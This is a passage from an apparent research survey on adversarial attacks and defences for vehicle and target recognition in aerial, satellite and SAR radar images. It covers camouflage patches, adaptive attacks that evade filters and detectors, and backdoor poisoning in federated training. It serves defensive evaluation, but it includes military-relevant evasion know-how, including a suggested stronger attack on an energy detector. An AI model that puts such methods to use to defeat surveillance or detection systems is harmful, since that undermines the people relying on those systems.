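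| Car and patch | Street, sun | Street, shade | Street, moving | Car park |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, roof | 25% | 26% | 34% | 51% (sun) |
| White, roof | 29% | 20% | 29% | 75% (sun) |
| Blue, roof | – | – | – | 21% (shade) |
| Grey, strips | 43% | – | – | – |
| White, strips | 75% | – | – | – |

The scores thus fell by 25 to 80 percent, although the paper's text gives an upper figure of 85 percent. The patch hides a car only if it lowers the score below the detector's threshold. If the white car in the car park started at about 0.9, its average score with the patch was still nearly 0.7, well above the usual threshold of 0.5. The blue car's large drop is also less impressive than it looks, because the detector was less confident about that car to begin with.

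Sun or shade made little difference in the street. The grey car's score was almost the same in both, and the white car's patch worked somewhat better in shade. The difference between the street and the car park was much larger. In sunlight, the roof patch left the grey car with 25 percent of its score in the street and 51 percent in the car park, and the white car with 29 and 75 percent. The car park images were taken from higher up, which may explain the difference, but the camera, surroundings and patches also differed.

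The weather tests used edited images, in which artificial rain, snow, fog and autumn leaves moderately weakened the patches. In the street images, the roof patch lowered scores by an average of 62 percent, compared with 71 percent without the weather effects, and the strips lowered them by 71 percent, compared with 81. In the car park, the average reduction was 77 percent, compared with 88. Du and colleagues expected that including weather when computing the patches would help, but those patches did worse than the others, even in artificial bad weather, and the team does not explain why.

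The physical tests did not include a random-pattern patch as a control, although the tests on edited images did. In clear edited images, random patches lowered scores by 22 to 29 percent in the street and 51 percent in the car park. Part of the fall in the real videos may therefore come from covering the roof with any pattern. A random print might have worked just as well on the white car in the car park, whose score fell by only a quarter.

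Edited images also gave the wrong ranking of the two designs, as the strips did better than the roof patch in those images but worse on the real street. The Australian and Chinese teams independently found that the design that performs best in digital tests may not perform best in physical ones.

### Infrared, combined sensors and foundation models

A coloured print that works in visible light may be invisible to a thermal camera, which records heat. Attacks on thermal images therefore need materials that alter the apparent temperature. The survey by Mei and colleagues includes two such studies, both on pedestrian detectors. The first used two types of patch, and the second extended the idea to clothing with a pattern like a QR code. A vehicle would be a different problem, because its temperature changes as the engine runs and cools.

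Combining sensors should make an attack harder, since the same object has to fool all of them, but an attack is still possible. The survey also lists MSF-ADV, an attack on driverless cars that combine a camera with lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The attacker knew the system fully and used a three-dimensional object. Camera and lidar both respond to the object's shape, so an attacker can affect both by changing it. Optical images and radar have less in common. A paper print hardly affects microwaves, and a small metal reflector that appears bright in a radar image may be inconspicuous in a photograph. An army hiding an aircraft from both would probably need a separate method for each, and the two methods could interfere with each other.

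An attacker could also intervene during pan-sharpening, when software merges the sharp black-and-white image and the coarser colour image that many satellites take. The survey describes two attacks in which a network generates a merged image that looks normal but misleads a detector. The attacker must control the processing software, so these attacks target the computer system rather than the scene in front of the camera.

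The 43 networks in the Xi'an benchmark include no foundation models, which are large networks that a developer trains once on a great many images and others then adapt to particular tasks. They also include no vision-language models, a related type that answers questions about an image in words. The benchmark's rankings are therefore weak evidence about either type, but its finding that perturbations transfer well within a family of networks may still apply. If it does, recognition systems built on the same public foundation model may share weaknesses, and an attacker could use that model as a surrogate. This is plausible but needs tests on aerial images, because adapting a model to a new task also changes how it responds.

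### From scale models and drones to satellites

Resolution limits attacks on cars more than attacks on aircraft. In an image with 30-centimetre pixels, which is very fine for a commercial satellite, the Australian roof patch would cover about four pixels by three, and the strips would be narrower than one pixel. The roof pattern was computed at 200 by 160 pixels, so the satellite would lose almost all its detail and record a few blocks of blended colour. A satellite's colour image is often several times coarser than this. A detector could still misread those blocks, but the Australian test gives no reason to expect it.

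A pattern around a large aircraft would survive much better. At a scale of 1:400, a print ten centimetres across corresponds to 40 metres on the ground, or about 133 pixels at 30 centimetres per pixel. But an army would have to print and lay out about 1,600 square metres of pattern for each aircraft and keep it flat and clean.

The distance also matters because a satellite photographs the ground through the whole atmosphere, where haze lowers the contrast and shifts the colours. A camera one metre above a 1:400 model corresponds to a height of only 400 metres. To match a satellite at 500 kilometres, it would have to be 1.25 kilometres above the model. The Australian team varied contrast by up to 20 percent during the computation, and the Xi'an team varied the lighting. Neither method includes a model of the atmosphere, and the Australian results with artificial weather suggest that adding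 one might not help.

Satellites also often photograph the ground at an angle. At 30 degrees from the vertical, a part of an aircraft five metres above the ground appears about three metres away from the point directly below it. A background pattern cut to the aircraft's outline would then no longer fit, and the aircraft would hide some of the pattern behind it. The Xi'an photographs from different angles include this effect, but a reader can't tell how much of it the pattern tolerates without knowing the range of angles. The aircraft's shadow would also move across the pattern during the day.

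The evidence is therefore strongest for images taken from aircraft or drones flying low over the target, when the detector is similar to the attacker's surrogate. The results on model aircraft justify a full-scale satellite test of a background pattern, but the results on cars apply poorly to satellite images because the patches are too small.

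## Experiments on defence

A defender can train the network to resist attacks, clean each image before the network classifies it, or flag images that look manipulated. Researchers in China and the United States have tried all three on radar images, and several report that accuracy under attack rose from almost zero to over 90 percent. Most of these high figures come from tests in which the attacker did not take the defence into account, and attackers who do usually have more success.

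### Attackers who know about the defence

Suppose a defender puts a filter g in front of a network f. An attacker who does not know about the filter looks for a perturbation δ that raises the loss L(f(x + δ), y), and the filter may then remove it. An informed attacker raises L(f(g(x + δ)), y) instead, so the search finds only perturbations that still work after filtering. If the defender uses a detector that gives each image a suspicion score M, the informed attacker can maximise

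L(f(x + δ), y) − λ · M(x + δ)

where λ sets how much the attacker cares about escaping notice. Researchers call these adaptive attacks.

When a filter makes the gradient hard to compute, an attacker can use BPDA, which runs the image through the real filter but calculates the gradient as if the filter had changed nothing. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that BPDA works fairly well against averaging filters and JPEG compression, which barely alter a clean image, but much less well against filters built on generative models, which alter clean images considerably. A generative filter that withstands BPDA may therefore still fail against an attacker who computes the true gradient.

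*Keep It Real* (2025), a study of defences based on image compression, notes that researchers have often overstated the robustness of defences they did not test with strong, tailored attacks. A wartime opponent may not know which defence a radar uses, but could still prepare such attacks, because many defences are public and can be copied around a surrogate network. A network that withstands a fully informed attacker should also withstand less informed ones who work within the same limits, whereas a defence that stops only uninformed attackers depends on secrecy. Many of the experiments below make the odd assumption that the attacker knows every weight of the undefended network but nothing about the defence.

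A radar network can also appear robust to attack merely because it relies on the background, so changes to the vehicle hardly affect it. Zhang and colleagues call this "negative robustness".

### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training puts the attacker's problem inside the defender's:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part searches the allowed set S for the perturbation that most increases the network's loss. The outer part adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss on the resulting images. Because each adjustment changes the weights, the program must then repeat the attack. With a ten-step PGD attack, each adjustment takes about eleven forward-and-backward passes through the network instead of one.

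Peng and colleagues trained A-ConvNet in this way twice, once with their scatterer attack SMGAA and once with PGD at a limit of 4/255. To save time, the training version of SMGAA tried one set of three scatterers for 20 rounds, whereas the test version tries 100 sets for up to 90. The table shows the share of images that each network classified correctly:

| Test images | Ordinary training | Trained on scatterers | Trained on PGD |
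|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.1% | 97.4% | 96.5% |
| One scatterer | 39.6% | 80.8% | 39.3% |
| Two scatterers | 17.6% | 62.5% | 19.3% |
| Three scatterers | 8.1% | 46.3% | 10.9% |
| PGD | 41.9% | 13.4% | 86.5% |

Each defence worked against the attack used in training and reduced clean accuracy by less than two percentage points. Training on scatterers raised accuracy against three scatterers from 8.1 to 46.3 percent, even though the test attack used a much more intensive search than the training attack, and it also helped against one or two scatterers. But PGD training gave almost no protection against scatterers, and scatterer training made the network much more vulnerable to PGD.

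Most of this follows from the formula, which lowers the loss only for perturbations in S. The two attacks use very different sets: scatterers change a small group of pixels by far more than 4/255, whereas PGD changes thousands of pixels slightly. Training on one set therefore does not constrain how the network handles the other.

The fall from 41.9 to 13.4 percent needs a further explanation, which may be that the scatterer-trained network learned to rely less on isolated bright spots and more on the faint detail across the image that PGD manipulates. Peng and colleagues did not test this, and their comparison includes no network trained on both attacks.

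If an opponent can choose the more effective attack against each network, three scatterers reduce the ordinary network's accuracy to 8.1 percent, PGD reduces the scatterer-trained network's to 13.4 percent, and three scatterers reduce the PGD-trained network's to 10.9 percent. Against such an opponent, scatterer training adds only 5.3 percentage points of accuracy and PGD training only 2.8.

This calculation somewhat understates the value of scatterer training, because nobody on the ground can add a PGD pattern to a radar image. However, many of SMGAA's scatterers lie in the vehicle's shadow, where the radar cannot reach, so part of the training was against attacks that could not happen either. The results also give no reason to expect protection against altered coatings or jamming signals, which change the image in other ways. *NADD* (2026) describes the same limitation in adversarial training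 generally, which performs well against the perturbations used in training but worse against unseen ones.

Peng and colleagues appear to have computed the attacks separately for each trained network, since accuracy under PGD would probably not have dropped to 13.4 percent if the perturbations had been designed for the ordinary network. The experiment therefore seems to test the defence against an attacker who knows about it, because adversarial training changes only a network's weights. However, it covers only one small network, and the scatterer-trained version still misclassified more than half of the images with three scatterers. Its average confidence in the wrong class for those errors was 80.7 percent, compared with 91.0 percent without the training.

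### Self-supervised training at NUDT

Adversarial training needs many labelled images, which are scarce for radar, and it can sharply reduce accuracy on unaltered images. To avoid both problems, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2021) proposed unsupervised adversarial contrastive learning (UACL) in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Learning for Robust SAR Target Recognition*. The team, mainly from NUDT, included several people who had co-written the earlier study of attacks on ship images.

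UACL first trains a network without labels. It makes a randomly altered copy of an image, for instance by cropping or blurring it, and then searches for a small perturbation of the original that makes the network's internal representation of it differ as much as possible from that of the copy. It then adjusts the weights to bring the two representations closer together, so that the network learns to represent an image in much the same way with or without a perturbation. Ordinary training with labels then teaches the network to identify the vehicles.

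The team tested the method on ResNet18 with MSTAR images. The table shows a selection of its results, with accuracy in percent:

| Training method | Clean | PGD, 8/255 | PGD, 16/255 | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.65 | 2.02 | 1.86 | 14.85 |
| BYOL, self-supervised without attacked images | 99.51 | 29.15 | 4.99 | 97.20 |
| Standard adversarial training | 86.23 | 79.13 | 69.98 | 84.91 |
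| UACL | 95.09 | 80.92 | 60.74 | 93.20 |
| UACL plus a fast form of adversarial training | 96.99 | 95.38 | 92.16 | 96.82 |

The team computed all the attacks on the ordinary network and then tested the defended networks on the same images. The experiment therefore measures how well perturbations transfer from an undefended network to a defended one, not how well a defended network would withstand a direct attack.

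BYOL is not a defence and is never trained on attacked images, yet it scored 97.20 percent against C&W, higher than any of the defences. C&W's minimal changes seldom fool a second network. On the ship images, the network with standard adversarial training classified 60.47 percent correctly both when they were clean and under each of nine attacks, so the attacks evidently had no effect on it.

The paper warns that weak tests can give "a false sense of robustness". It attacks only the standard classifier so that all the defences face the same images, but this favours any network that differs from the standard one.

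The results for clean images do not depend on the attack and are more convincing. UACL lost 2.56 percentage points of clean accuracy, whereas standard adversarial training lost 11.42. When only 10 percent of the training images were labelled, clean accuracy was 42.76 percent with standard adversarial training, 64.45 percent with UACL and 77.15 percent with ordinary training. Pretraining UACL on MSTAR with a single graphics card took about 17.5 hours, compared with 25 and 29 hours for two older self-supervised defences.

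### ARMOR: making a robust network fit on a satellite

An American study shows more clearly how adversarial training performs under direct attack. Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, trained three networks on ten-step PGD and then attacked each with 20-step PGD, using the network's own weights. The perturbation limit was 8/255 in both training and attack.

The main aim of the University of Southern California team was to make robust networks small enough for a satellite's computer. Its program removes the parts of the network that contribute least to robustness relative to the computing time they take. It then retrains the network on attacked images and stores most of the remaining weights with less precision. These are the results on MSTAR:

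| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Size after compression | Clean accuracy after compression | Accuracy under PGD after compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attn-CNN | 97.57% | 75.71% | 0.54 MB, from 1.96 | 97.48% | 73.77% |
| AlexNet | 92.29% | 75.42% | 12.50 MB, from 228.12 | 92.41% | 73.11% |
| Two-Stream | 94.76% | 83.79% | 0.18 MB, from 1.01 | 94.06% | 82.47% |

Before compression, accuracy under attack was 11 to 22 percentage points below clean accuracy. In the NUDT study, the gap for UACL combined with adversarial training was less than two points under the same limit. The networks differ, but the NUDT study's easier test probably explains much of the difference.

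On FUSAR-Ship, the three uncompressed networks recognised only 45 to 55 percent of clean images and 39 to 42 percent of attacked ones. Wickramasinghe and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to the difficulty of the dataset, which has far more images of some ship types than of others.

Compression reduced robustness by at most 2.3 percentage points in these tests. On a programmable chip with resources comparable to chips built for space, versions designed for speed classified an image in 0.49 milliseconds with AlexNet and 3.33 milliseconds with Attn-CNN. Their accuracy under PGD was about 71 percent. Adversarial training therefore requires extra computation mainly on the ground, before the network goes into service.

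In ARMOR, the attacker knows the defended network but uses only PGD, the same kind of attack as in training. Two of ARMOR's authors had earlier helped to develop OTSA, an attack that adds scatterers to a vehicle, but the robustness figures don't cover it. The results for A-ConvNet suggest that a PGD-trained network might do little better against scatterers than an ordinary one.

### Cleaning the image first

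A filter leaves the classifier unchanged and tries to remove the perturbation from each image before classification, which researchers call purification. One widely used method, DiffPure, comes from work on photographs in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie et al., 2022). It uses a diffusion model, a network that has learned to turn random noise into realistic images step by step. DiffPure adds enough noise to the attacked image to mask the perturbation, then uses the diffusion model to remove the noise.

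In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) describe a trade-off in which more noise removes more of the perturbation but makes the original image harder to recover. They train their diffusion model to turn noisy attacked images back into clean ones. The trade-off may be worse for radar, because a vehicle consists of a few dozen bright pixels, which leaves the model little to rebuild it from.

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure with attacks that computed gradients through the entire defence, but they compared it with earlier purification methods using an attack based on BPDA, which is a weaker test of a generative filter. Under that attack, DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small photographs, was 11.31 percentage points higher than that of the earlier methods. Purification seldom restores the original image, however. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*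 found that it usually weakens or redirects the perturbation, part of which can remain for a determined attacker to exploit.

*Dual-Domain Adversarial Purification for Robust Remote Sensing Scene Classification* (2026), from Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, is designed to deal with the perturbations that remain in optical images, and does so in two stages. First, a diffusion model reduces the fine detail where perturbations tend to concentrate while preserving the structure of the scene. The second stage compares the classifier's early features with those of unattacked images. It then randomly switches off feature channels, most often those that are easily disturbed in images whose features have shifted. The team reports consistent improvements on two sets of aerial scenes with several classifiers and attacks. The abstract does not mention an attacker who knew about both stages.

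*Scattering-guided class-irrelevant filtering for adversarially robust SAR automatic target recognition* (2026), from the same university, describes another defence, this one for radar. The defence uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it from that code. The vehicle's strongest scattering points guide the compression, because their arrangement changes less under attack than the image's appearance does. During training, the network learns to separate out and discard information that does not help to identify the vehicle. A final step restores some of the spatial detail lost in compression.

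On MSTAR, this method classified over 90 percent of images correctly under weak perturbations and above 60 percent under stronger ones. It relies on scattering points, which suits it to faint pixel changes because these barely move the bright spots. Added reflectors could be a harder test because they create new bright spots of the kind the method relies on. The abstract reports no test against an attacker who knows the defence, and *Iterative Window Mean Filter* (2024) notes that purification with autoencoders can be vulnerable to such attackers. The 90 percent figure is therefore best read as accuracy against the attacks the team ran.

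### Voting over imagined radar views

In *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026), Brignac, Tian and colleagues at the University of Arizona generate new views of the vehicle instead of cleaning the image. A diffusion model takes the attacked image and the radar's viewing angles and produces images of how the vehicle might look from other angles. The classifier labels each of these images, and the most frequent label becomes the final result. The team expects the new views to preserve the vehicle's identity but not the perturbation.

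With ten generated views, the classifier's accuracy on clean MSTAR images was 94.72 percent, compared with 90 percent without the defence. The defence raised accuracy from zero to 94.18 percent under the strongest PGD attack, and from 30.51 to 85.63 percent under an OTSA attack with three scatterers. Randomized smoothing, an older method that votes over copies of the image with random noise added, achieved at most about 21 percent under PGD and sometimes zero. Unlike the Arizona method, randomized smoothing can come with a mathematical guarantee for small perturbations.

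The Arizona defence is one of the few tested against both pixel changes and scatterers, and the same mechanism worked against both, which is an advantage over the adversarial training that Peng and colleagues tested. But the strongest pixel attack was limited to changes of 0.005, about 1.3 brightness steps out of 255, or one sixth of ARMOR's limit. Brignac and colleagues also computed every attack on the undefended classifier. An attacker who knew about the defence would target the diffusion model too and try to make it generate views of the wrong vehicle. The team leaves this test to future work.

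The method is also slow. If generating a view takes time C_g and classifying it takes C_f, then N views take N × (C_g + C_f), and a diffusion model has to run many steps to generate each view. That would seriously burden the kind of small computer ARMOR was designed for.

### NUDT's energy detector

A detector tries to recognise that someone has manipulated an image, without necessarily finding the correct label. *Energy-Based Adversarial Example Detection for SAR Images* (2022), from NUDT, calculates an "energy" from the classifier's raw scores f₁, f₂ and so on, before the final step turns them into probabilities:

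E(x) = −log(sum over i of exp(fᵢ(x)))

The largest score dominates the sum. A clean image usually has low energy because one class gets a very high score, while many attacked images get no such score and have higher energy. The detector rejects images with energy above a threshold, which the team set so that 95 percent of clean images in a small validation set would pass. A second version retrains the classifier slightly to widen the energy gap between clean and attacked images.

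The team was especially concerned with perturbations confined to part of the image, since these would be easier to produce physically. It tested perturbations of the whole image, a box of 64 by 64 pixels, the vehicle and its shadow, and the vehicle alone. Two older detectors that examine the network's internal features became much less reliable as the region shrank, and a standard measure of detection fell by nearly 20 percent in the worst case. The energy gap persisted for all four regions.

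The energy formula requires no knowledge of where the perturbation is, but tuning the detector requires examples of attacks. The team left out combinations of attack and region with a success rate below 10 percent because these provided too few images for retraining. This implies that the team tuned the detector separately for each combination. If so, the results assume that the defender has a good idea of both the attack and the perturbed region. A stricter test would tune the detector on one region and use it on another.

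The detector had trouble with BIM, a version of FGSM that takes repeated steps, except when the perturbation was confined to the vehicle or to the vehicle and its shadow. The team suggests that repeated steps produce images more like those in the training set. A related explanation, based on the energy formula, is that repeated steps can raise the wrong class's score to as high as the right class's score on a clean image, which makes the energy low again.

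This is one of the few radar defences whose authors tested it against an attacker who knew about it. They changed FGSM and BIM to maximise the loss minus 0.1 times the energy, and the success rate of both attacks fell below 10 percent. They conclude that the detector has a preliminary ability to resist adaptive attacks.

The formula suggests that the attack was poorly designed. Energy is lowest when some class has a very high score, and on a clean image that class is the correct one. For an image that the network labels correctly with 99 percent confidence, the combined objective gives the true class's score a weight of +0.09 and all the other scores together a weight of +0.01. The first step therefore tends to increase the network's confidence in the correct class. A better attack would choose one wrong class and raise its score, which would both change the label and lower the energy. The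 weaker attack's failure is little evidence of whether the detector would catch the better one.

### Bayesian networks that measure their own uncertainty

Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR*, of the University of Southern California and the US Army's research laboratory, built a detector for OTSA's scatterers. They used Bayesian neural networks, in which each weight is a range of plausible values instead of a single number. The program classifies the same image several times, drawing new weights each time, and measures how much the answers disagree:

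uncertainty = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

H is the entropy, which is high when the predicted probability is spread over many classes. The difference is large when each draw gives one class a high probability but that class varies between draws. The team expects a large difference for attacked images because they resemble nothing in the training data.

The detector caught 66 to 86 percent of attacked images when the team accepted false alarms on 10 percent of clean images, and 81 to 92 percent when the team accepted them on 20 percent. If ten of 1,000 vehicles carried scatterers, a false-alarm rate of 10 percent would produce 99 false alarms and seven to nine correct ones, and someone would have to examine them all.

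The program highlights the pixels that most influenced the answer. With 100 pixels highlighted, about one percent of the image, the map covered 69 to 94 percent of the scatterers. Such a map could show an analyst where to look, which the energy detector cannot do. It would not help against PGD, whose changes cover the whole image.

Ye and colleagues chose the alarm threshold using 50 attacked images from the same attack they then tested. They did not test an attacker who tries to lower the network's uncertainty as well as change its label. Such an attacker would look for scatterers that push all the draws towards the same wrong class, which may be difficult with one or two scatterers that have to stay on the vehicle.

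### Combining defences for aircraft recognition

Shen, Chen and Zhong (2026) combined all three approaches in *Robustness of Radar Intelligent Recognition Models Under Adversarial Samples Attacks*. They work at the Shanghai Electro-Mechanical Engineering Institute and a national laboratory for target recognition in Changsha. Their system recognises air targets from range profiles, which show how strongly a target reflects radar at each distance. It uses a fast form of adversarial training, an autoencoder that removes noise from the input, and a check for anomalies after classification.

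The team tested the combination on 6,000 measured samples from three types of air target, using FGSM, PGD and a transfer attack. It cut the attack success rate to 9.2 percent. It also reduced accuracy on clean samples by 2.1 percentage points and made recognition less than 20 percent slower, so it appears much more practical for real-time use than generating ten radar images per target.

The measured data make this study more realistic than those based on simulated vehicles. But it did not test whether a target could mislead a working radar in the field, since FGSM and PGD alter recorded data by calculation. The network also has to distinguish only three types of target, which is easier than distinguishing MSTAR's ten. Several layers of defence should help against an attacker who doesn't know about them, since a perturbation has to get past them all. An attacker who does know could include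 all three layers in a single calculation, and the abstract mentions no such attack.

### NADAFD: a defence against backdoors

Backdoors call for a different defence because the attacker interferes with training. *Noise-Aware and Dynamically Adaptive Federated Defense Framework for SAR Image Target Recognition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies backdoors in federated learning, in which several sites train a shared network without exchanging their images. Each site trains a copy on its own data and sends the changed weights to a central server, which combines them. A malicious site can plant a backdoor in the shared network by poisoning its own images, which the server never sees.

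The defence, NADAFD, comes from a team based mainly at Chinese civilian universities. It has three parts:

1. The server splits each site's changes into coarse and fine components with wavelets. It looks for components whose strength varies unusually between sites, which may be traces of a trigger.
2. It creates training images that combine a suspected trigger with realistic speckle and sends them to the sites, so that the shared network learns to resist the trigger.
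3. It gives each site a "health score" based on how much its weight changes and predictions have shifted since the previous round. It gives less weight to sites with large shifts and ignores those above a threshold.

In the experiments, ten sites trained on MSTAR or on ship images for 200 rounds, with half of them taking part in each. The trigger was a bright patch of three by three pixels, which the attackers blended into the coarse structure of the image. With three malicious sites, MSTAR images and plain averaging of the weights, the trigger produced the attacker's label on 98.6 percent of images. The best older defence reduced this to 24.8 percent and NADAFD to 10.2 percent. Accuracy on clean images was 83.54 percent with plain averaging and 88.37 percent with NADAFD. When no site was malicious, their accuracies differed by less than 0.1 percentage points.

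The paper reports a backdoor success rate of 10.2 percent, but its section on choosing settings gives a rate below 3 percent, apparently with the same share of malicious sites. Even the higher rate is a clear improvement on the older defences.

Hou and colleagues stress that attackers may change their strategy from round to round, but they test only attackers who poison the data once or in every round. They do not test attackers who design their updates to escape the wavelet check or keep a good health score. Keeping a good score might not be difficult, because the score measures change over time, and a site that had poisoned its data in the same way from the start would look steady.

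NADAFD also protects against only one way of planting a backdoor. It compares sites with one another and assumes that the server is honest. Gao and colleagues see a risk that developers with few radar images will use a ready-made network that already contains a backdoor. If all the sites started from the same network of this kind, the server might find no difference between them.

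## How the attack and defence literatures compare

Only one of the three reviews in the *Journal of Radars*, by Gao and colleagues (2023), tabulates both attacks and defences for radar. It lists about twice as many attacks as defences, though that ratio depends heavily on which papers a reviewer includes. Attack and defence papers test on similar numbers of networks and mostly on the same dataset, but defence papers have seldom tested against attacks that follow radar physics.

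### Counting the studies

Counting each row of the review's tables as one study gives 14 attacks on two-dimensional radar images, four attacks on range profiles and nine defences. The NUDT paper by Peng and colleagues is counted as both an attack and a defence, so the tables cover 26 papers. Attacks outnumber defences by 18 to nine, or by 14 to nine without the range profiles. Gao and colleagues knew of no defence for range profiles.

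Two corrections would widen the gap, making the count 19 to eight. One of the nine defence teams tested its method only on UC-Merced, a set of aerial photographs. The review also cites a 2021 attack by Du and Zhang that Gao and colleagues left out of their table.

In 2024, Ruan and colleagues covered only attacks. Their two tables of earlier work list 46 methods from 42 papers, about three times as many papers as the 2023 table. Part of the difference is older work that the 2023 table omits. At least six of the missing papers date from 2020 or 2021, including the first tests on ship images.

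*Towards Adversarial Robustness of SAR ATR via GANs and Deep Learning* (Arun, Soni and Raj, 2026) could give the opposite impression, because it reviews work from 2016 to 2025 and concentrates on defences. Its table of threats lists only four attacks, and one of those, ODIN, is a method for detecting unfamiliar images. The review doesn't count studies, and no newer review appears to count both attack and defence studies.

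Some papers are also hard to classify as attack or defence. *Enhancing SAR-ATR Systems' Resistance to S2M Attacks via FUA*, from Northwestern Polytechnical University, improves surrogate models so that attacks computed on simulated images transfer better to networks trained on measured images, although its title suggests a defence. A 2020 paper by Inkawhich, Davis, Majumder and colleagues is about making radar recognition more robust to noise. Ruan and colleagues cite it as an example of a PGD attack, while Gao and colleagues list what seems to be the same paper as a defence.

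The ratio is reversed in research on ordinary photographs, at least in the 2021 review by Sun and colleagues, which lists 60 defences and 32 attacks. The review is mainly about robustness, which may be why it includes more defences. Even so, the contrast is large enough to cast doubt on any explanation that would apply equally to photographs and radar.

### Networks, datasets and opponents

The 2023 tables also show how each side tested its methods:

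| | 14 attacks on two-dimensional images | 9 defences |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of network types | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| Studies that used MSTAR | 13 | 8 |
| Studies that used MSTAR alone | 10 | 7 |
| Studies that included an attacker with limited knowledge | 5 | 2 |
| Studies with perturbations designed for physical production | 3 | 1 |

These counts include SARbake in MSTAR, although the review lists it as a separate dataset, because SARbake only marks which pixels of the MSTAR images belong to the vehicle, its shadow and the ground. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) use it for that purpose in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*. The network averages are somewhat low because the review groups similar networks. For example, Peng and colleagues attacked eight networks, but the table lists five types.

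The clearest difference is in the last row. By 2023, some attack teams had begun to build perturbations from models of radar scattering, but eight of the nine defence teams had tested only against attacks devised for photographs, such as FGSM and DeepFool. Only Peng and colleagues tested against a scatterer attack, which was their own. Most teams had therefore not tested their defences against the perturbations that an opponent on the ground might be able to produce.

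Some later defence teams used harder tests. *FACTUAL* (2024) tests its method against both PGD and the scatterer attack OTSA, but measures robust accuracy only on new images altered by the kinds of attack used in training. Wickramasinghe and colleagues tested ARMOR's networks only against PGD.

Papers on attacks seldom test them on defended networks. Zhang and colleagues at Fudan are an exception. They tested their warping attack, SRAW, on a ResNet with three defences. JPEG compression lowered PGD's success rate from 79.13 to 46.24 percent but SRAW's only from 81.73 to 78.60 percent. Randomized smoothing hardly affected either attack. These results are more useful to a defender than another high fooling rate on an unprotected network.

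The papers also lack a common baseline. Arun and colleagues report that an undefended network still recognised 52.1 percent of images under PGD with a limit of 8/255. In the NUDT test of self-supervised training, an ordinary ResNet18 recognised 2.02 percent under the same limit. Such a large difference suggests that one of the attacks ran far below full strength, which would make a defence tested against it look much better.

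Neither the 2023 nor the 2024 review records which teams released their code, so attack and defence papers can't be fairly compared on code release. The Fudan team has published the code for SRAW. *Scattering-guided class-irrelevant filtering for adversarially robust SAR automatic target recognition*, a defence paper from Northwestern Polytechnical, promised to release its code once a journal accepted the paper. Public code matters more for defences, because other researchers need it to design an attack against the complete system.

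Even with identical tests, the evidence for a defence would be weaker, because a failed attack proves much less than a successful one.

### How MSTAR affects both sides

MSTAR has few vehicle types, nearly identical training and test angles, and little variety of terrain. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *ATRNet-STAR* that the programme collected data at three grassy sites, but most of the public images come from one. Some teams make the test easier still. Zhang and colleagues split the MSTAR images at random, with three quarters for training. Shaya warns that a random split puts near-copies in both the training and test sets, because images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are nearly identical.

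Li and colleagues, a team at NUDT, measured how much networks rely on the ground. They divided each image into the vehicle (V), its shadow (S) and the surrounding ground (G), and calculated each region's Shapley value, a measure from game theory of what one player adds to a team. For the ground, the formula works out as

φ(G) = ⅓[v(G) − v(∅)] + ⅙[v(G,V) − v(V)] + ⅙[v(G,S) − v(S)] + ⅓[v(G,V,S) − v(V,S)]

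Here v is the network's score for the true class when noise replaces every region except those in brackets. Each term is the amount the ground adds to that score when combined with a different set of the other regions.

The ground's share of the total ranged from 27 percent in AM-CNN, a radar network, to 50 percent in ConvNeXt-Tiny, and was 36 percent in A-ConvNet. For four vehicle types, the vehicle itself lowered A-ConvNet's score for the correct answer. One cause is that the brightness contrast between vehicle and ground varies by class in the same way in the training and test images. When the team randomised this contrast, the networks relied less on the ground, but large networks still recognised its texture.

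This reliance gives attackers an easy target that may not exist in a network trained on varied terrain. It can also produce the "negative robustness" that comes from ignoring the vehicle, and it makes detectors look more reliable than they may be. Gao and colleagues note that existing detectors can tell normal images from abnormal ones but cannot distinguish an attack from a vehicle type the network has never seen. MSTAR tests seldom reveal this problem because every clean image shows a familiar vehicle on familiar ground.

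Comparing results is difficult even among studies that use the MSTAR dataset. Liu and colleagues refer to more than 50 ways researchers have set up experiments with it. They also found that over half of studies on radar target recognition still rely on it, although accuracy on its basic test has been close to 99 percent for years.

### ATRNet-STAR, a larger Chinese dataset

Liu and colleagues built ATRNet-STAR at NUDT to replace MSTAR. A radar on a drone imaged 40 types of civilian vehicle in a city, at a factory, in woodland, and on bare soil and sandstone, using two frequency bands, four polarisations and four depression angles. The team counts 194,324 images, but Shaya points out that this includes two versions of each, so only about 97,000 are distinct.

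The dataset's seven standard tests measure robustness to natural changes, such as a new scene or viewing angle. No published study appears to have used the dataset to test adversarial attacks or defences, even though Peng Bowen, first author on the scatterer attack paper, helped create it.

Shaya's experiments show why such a study would be worthwhile. A ConvNeXt network trained on the sandstone and bare-soil images recognised 96.8 percent of vehicles in those scenes but only 22.8 percent in the other three. Blacking out the ground raised the second figure to 30.8 percent, so the unfamiliar background caused some of the errors. With no attacker involved, the network failed on 77 percent of the unaltered images from those three scenes, about the same as the average success rate of the Zhengzhou team's transfer attack on MSTAR with nine surrogates.

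A new viewing angle by itself also caused many errors. With the same amount of training data, average accuracy was 57 percent when the depression angle was 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45 degrees.

Training on more radar images did not solve the problem. SARATR-X, a foundation model trained on about 180,000 of them, recognised 16.8 percent of vehicles in the new scenes. When the vehicles were removed from the images in the two datasets' standard tests, it scored four to six percentage points higher than ConvNeXt, so it could draw even more information from the ground.

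A network that a defence keeps 90 percent accurate under attack on MSTAR may still fail on unfamiliar terrain, even without an attack. ATRNet-STAR would test both attacks and defences better, though its vehicles are cars, buses and trucks, so it can't test how a network would handle tanks.

### Why there are more attacks

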